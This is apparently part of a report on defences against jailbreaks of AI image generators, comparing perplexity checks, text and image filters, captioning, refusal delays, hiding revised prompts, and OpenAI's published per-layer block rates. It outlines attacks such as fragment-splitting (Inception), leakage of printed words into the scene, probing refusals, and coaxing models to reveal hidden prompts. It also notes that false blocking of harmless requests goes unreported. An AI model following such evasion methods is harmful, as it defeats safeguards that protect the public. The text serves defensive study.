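A service could block any conversation whose combined text has a perplexity above a threshold. If a language model assigned every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. A list such as "a dog on a beach, a red scarf, sunset" tends to have a higher perplexity than a normal sentence with the same content.

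Zhao and colleagues tried detecting attacks by perplexity and found severe false alarms, since honest users also build up their pictures in fragments. Their test probably made the method look worse than it is. To imitate honest users, they cut up finished harmless prompts in the same way that Inception cuts up harmful ones, so both sets had the same broken grammar, which is what perplexity detects. Real honest conversations might be easier to tell apart from attacks, so the false-alarm rate in practice is unknown. Even so, perplexity can at best detect that someone split a request, which isn't evidence of harm.

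### Keeping printed words out of the scene

A check on the combined text can't block every harsh word meant to be printed in the image, because some requests for such words are legitimate. Li and colleagues tried to let the words through but stop them from influencing the rest of the image.

FLUX-2-dev composes the scene before it finishes the lettering, so they identified the parts of the encoded prompt that mattered most for the printed words, masked them for the first 20 steps, and then restored them.

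Masking reduced the number of rendered-text attacks that leaked into the scene from 117 of 120 (97.5%) to 78 (65.0%), and the lettering in those pictures was no worse. On harmless prompts, the lettering became slightly less accurate. The share of requested words that appeared correctly fell from 98.5% to 95.0% on one benchmark. On another, whose pictures contain several separate pieces of text, it fell from 93.7% to 86.7%, so the share of missing or wrong words about doubled.

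That is a major drawback for a defense that still fails on nearly two-thirds of attacks. Li and colleagues tested it on one model and call it preliminary. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its image model from another company doesn't have.

For companies in that position, they suggest "leakage-aware" prompt enhancement, in which the rewriter accounts for leakage when it expands a prompt. In the bus station example, the rewriter could describe the waiting area fully but leave out the suitcase. This is more a research direction than a tested defense. The closest thing they tried was telling Qwen3-30B to ignore the meaning of the printed words, and most of the pictures were still unsafe.

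### Checking the finished picture

An output filter doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, because fragments that look harmless in the text combine in the image. Zhao and colleagues ran the Inception attack against 16 filter configurations to compare text filters with image filters.

| Filters | Arrangements tested | Average attack success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 3 | 45.3% | 40.0–48.7% |
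| Image only | 6 | 34.6% | 22.7–42.3% |
| Text and image | 7 | 33.6% | 28.7–43.7% |

Image filters clearly did better than text filters against this attack. Combinations of the two did only one percentage point better on average than image filters alone, but this is not a reliable measure of what a text filter adds, because the averages cover different products. LlavaGuard, the best image filter, is included in the image-only average but was not part of any combination.

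OpenAI's text and image moderators allow a fairer comparison. Inception succeeded 47.3% of the time against the text moderator, 30.7% against the image moderator and 28.7% against both. Using both lowered the success rate by almost 19 percentage points compared with the text moderator alone, and by two compared with the image moderator alone.

Small differences in these results mean little. One pair of filters let through 43.7% of attacks, while the same filters used alone let through 40.0% and 36.0%. Adding a second filter can't weaken the first, so the increase must come from chance or from the different path the attack took after each refusal.

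Filter quality seems to matter more than the number of filters. LlavaGuard, a model that reasons about pictures in language, held Inception's success rate to 22.7% by itself, lower than any pair of filters did. However, these tests counted only successful attacks, so LlavaGuard may have done better partly by blocking harmless pictures as well.

Image checks are slower and more expensive than text checks, as the divide-and-conquer study points out. When a check blocks an image, the service has also already paid to generate it.

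Zhao and colleagues also tried to improve the output filter. They reasoned that text moderators are more capable than image moderators, so they had a model caption each picture and gave the caption to a text moderator. The table shows Inception's success rate with this check and with the memory scanner.

| Defense | VBCDE | UnsafeDiff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text and image moderators | 32.3% | 28.7% |
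| The same, with the memory scanner | 27.7% | 21.3% |
| The same, with captioning added | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Captioning in place of the image moderator | 41.7% | 36.0% |

Captioning helped when used alongside image moderation but hurt when it replaced image moderation. A short caption can leave out the detail that makes a picture unacceptable, or describe it in neutral words. If a captioning model writes "a woman feeding pigeons under a red canopy", even a good text moderator has nothing to flag. An image moderator examines the picture itself and might recognize the canopy as an umbrella.

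When both checks run, an attack has to get past each of them:

share passing both = share passing the image moderator × share of those that also pass the caption check

The second factor can't be more than 1, so adding a check can't let more pictures through. The extra check helps whenever it catches something the first one missed. Replacing a check helps only if the new one is better, and captioning was not better than the check it replaced.

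The memory scanner, which the paper describes as the most effective defence, did best on UnsafeDiff, but adding captions did slightly better on VBCDE. With either defence, at least one attack in five still succeeded.

### Giving attackers less information

Many attacks improve by learning from refusals, so a service can also try to reveal less. Villa and colleagues propose six countermeasures, which they describe as relatively inexpensive patches:

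- Delay refusals. The service picks a waiting time at random from the pattern of its successful requests and sends the refusal only then, so that the timing doesn't show which filter acted.
- Hide the revised prompt from the user, and delete it from the chat once the image model has received it.
- Translate requests into a widely used language before the safety checks.
- Keep a temporary list of refused prompts and reject them at once if anyone sends them again.
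- Send the user's browser only what it needs, which would have prevented the leak in ChatGPT.
- Use the same filters on old and new models, so that attackers can't learn about one by comparing it with the other.

Only the delay was checked against data. Villa and colleagues showed that standard statistical distributions fit how long successful requests take well enough to draw realistic delays from them. Simply adding a random pause wouldn't work, because an attacker could repeat a request many times and compare the shortest responses.

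Their version has drawbacks too. Someone whose harmless request triggered a filter after one second might wait another ten seconds to learn that it was refused. It also can't hide a refusal that took longer than the chosen time, which could happen when the output filter rejects a finished picture.

The list of refused prompts would also stop an attacker from resending a prompt until the service happened to accept it. If the list required an exact match, though, an attacker could evade it by changing one letter.

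Apart from translation, these measures mainly make the service harder to study. None of them addresses the negation attack, and an attacker who already has a working prompt loses little if the revised prompts are no longer shown.

### Whether users should see what the rewriter changed

Hiding revised prompts most hinders attackers who are still learning how a service works. Villa and colleagues argue that telling the language model to keep its revised prompt secret isn't enough, because users can persuade language models to reveal secrets. They propose that the service replace the revised prompt in the conversation with the word "REDACTED", so the model no longer has the text to reveal.

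This creates a problem when a user asks for a variation on the last picture, because the language model needs the earlier description to keep the new picture consistent. Villa and colleagues suggest restoring that description only while the model writes the next revised prompt, then removing it before the model replies to the user.

If the rewritten prompt is hidden, users can't tell whether the service changed their request, so they don't know whether to reword it or complain. Researchers would also lose their best evidence of what rewriters do.

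The security gain from hiding revised prompts may also be small. Inception requires only feedback on whether each message succeeded, and it did well without any revised prompts. As a reasonable compromise, the service could tell users that it changed their request for safety reasons, and roughly what it changed, without showing the full text. This would still give attackers a signal but reveal much less about the rewriter's rules.

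### OpenAI's figures for each layer

OpenAI released its current image model, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports a total of 4 billion pictures a week across the company's products. OpenAI publishes safety results in documents called system cards, and its *Deployment safety* page lists one for Images 2.6. The figures below for separate layers come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026).

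That service checked requests before they reached the image system. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, then checked all the text and pictures going into the image generator, and later the finished picture. The check on the generator's input is in the same place as the memory scanner, so it can cover text the language model has assembled from a whole conversation.

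OpenAI tested the layers by generating pictures from prompts it had designed to break its rules. An automatic grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI then worked out which layers would have caught the pictures that broke the rules. It ran the test in the ordinary mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it draws.

| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
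|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The image layer was again stronger than the prompt layer, but the prompt layer contributed more than it did in the tests of Inception. In ordinary mode, the prompt layer caught 60 of the 87 pictures that the image layer missed. One likely reason for the difference is that Inception is designed specifically to defeat text filters.

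The two modes also show how softening interacts with the filters behind it. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, much as a rewriter does. The share of all pictures that would reach the user despite breaking the rules is

share that break the rules × share of those missed by both layers

The rate at which forbidden pictures were produced and got past the filters was about 0.9% (0.220 × 0.039) in ordinary mode and about 0.8% (0.067 × 0.125) in thinking mode. The rates are close because thinking mode produced forbidden pictures less than a third as often, but the filters missed a share of them about three times as large.

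The filters probably missed more because softening removed the obvious cases and left the subtle ones, which are harder for any filter to catch. If the filters had still missed only 3.9%, the final rate in thinking mode would have been under 0.3%. Developers therefore can't estimate the safety of a whole service by testing the rewriter and the filters separately and multiplying the results.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives results by type of content and no longer reports them separately for each layer of defence. On its test prompts, 1.09% of attempts with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other would have given the user a forbidden picture. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same prompts was 1.64%, and OpenAI found no statistically significant differences among the three rates. The 1.64% is almost twice the rate in Images 2.0's own card, so the two cards evidently used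 different tests.

The service avoided harm in very different ways depending on the type of content. With the higher-scoring version, it blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and drew a safe picture for 10.4%. For political prompts, it blocked 9.2% and drew a safe picture for 90.4%. Perhaps political subjects more often have an acceptable version that the model can draw instead. The political prompts may also have been milder, and the card doesn't separate pictures that were softened from those whose prompts were never likely to produce a forbidden image.

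### What the published figures leave out

Neither card gives the share of harmless requests that the service blocks by mistake. The main result for Images 2.0 is that about 99% of the test prompts had a safe outcome, but this counts every blocked picture as safe, including harmless ones. At 4 billion pictures a week, wrongly blocking one in a thousand would affect 4 million a week.

The card for Images 2.0 comes closest to addressing this in its account of biological risks. OpenAI tested the monitor for dangerous biological information on 772 pictures. OpenAI says the monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is comparable to that of its text systems, but gives no number.

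The cards also don't report separate results for requests spread over several turns, indirect references or harmful printed words. The Images 2.5 card puts jailbreak attempts in one category with religious figures and other subjects. OpenAI notes that its findings apply to a fixed set of test prompts, and such a set can't show how quickly attackers get around a new safeguard.

In June 2026, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026), the security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to draw sexualized and violent pictures by slightly altering a popular joke prompt. OpenAI said that it had acted on the findings. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts*, which appears to describe the same case, reports that small variations of the prompt still worked afterwards. Neither report gives a success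 rate.

*A Safety Report*, the summary page of an outside evaluation from January 2026, gives Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% on a set of harmful prompts and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 a rate of 40%. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's 99%, because the prompts and scoring were different. Nano Banana Pro tended to soften requests and draw something safer, while Seedream relied on blocking them, and when a request got past its filters, the picture was often extremely harmful.
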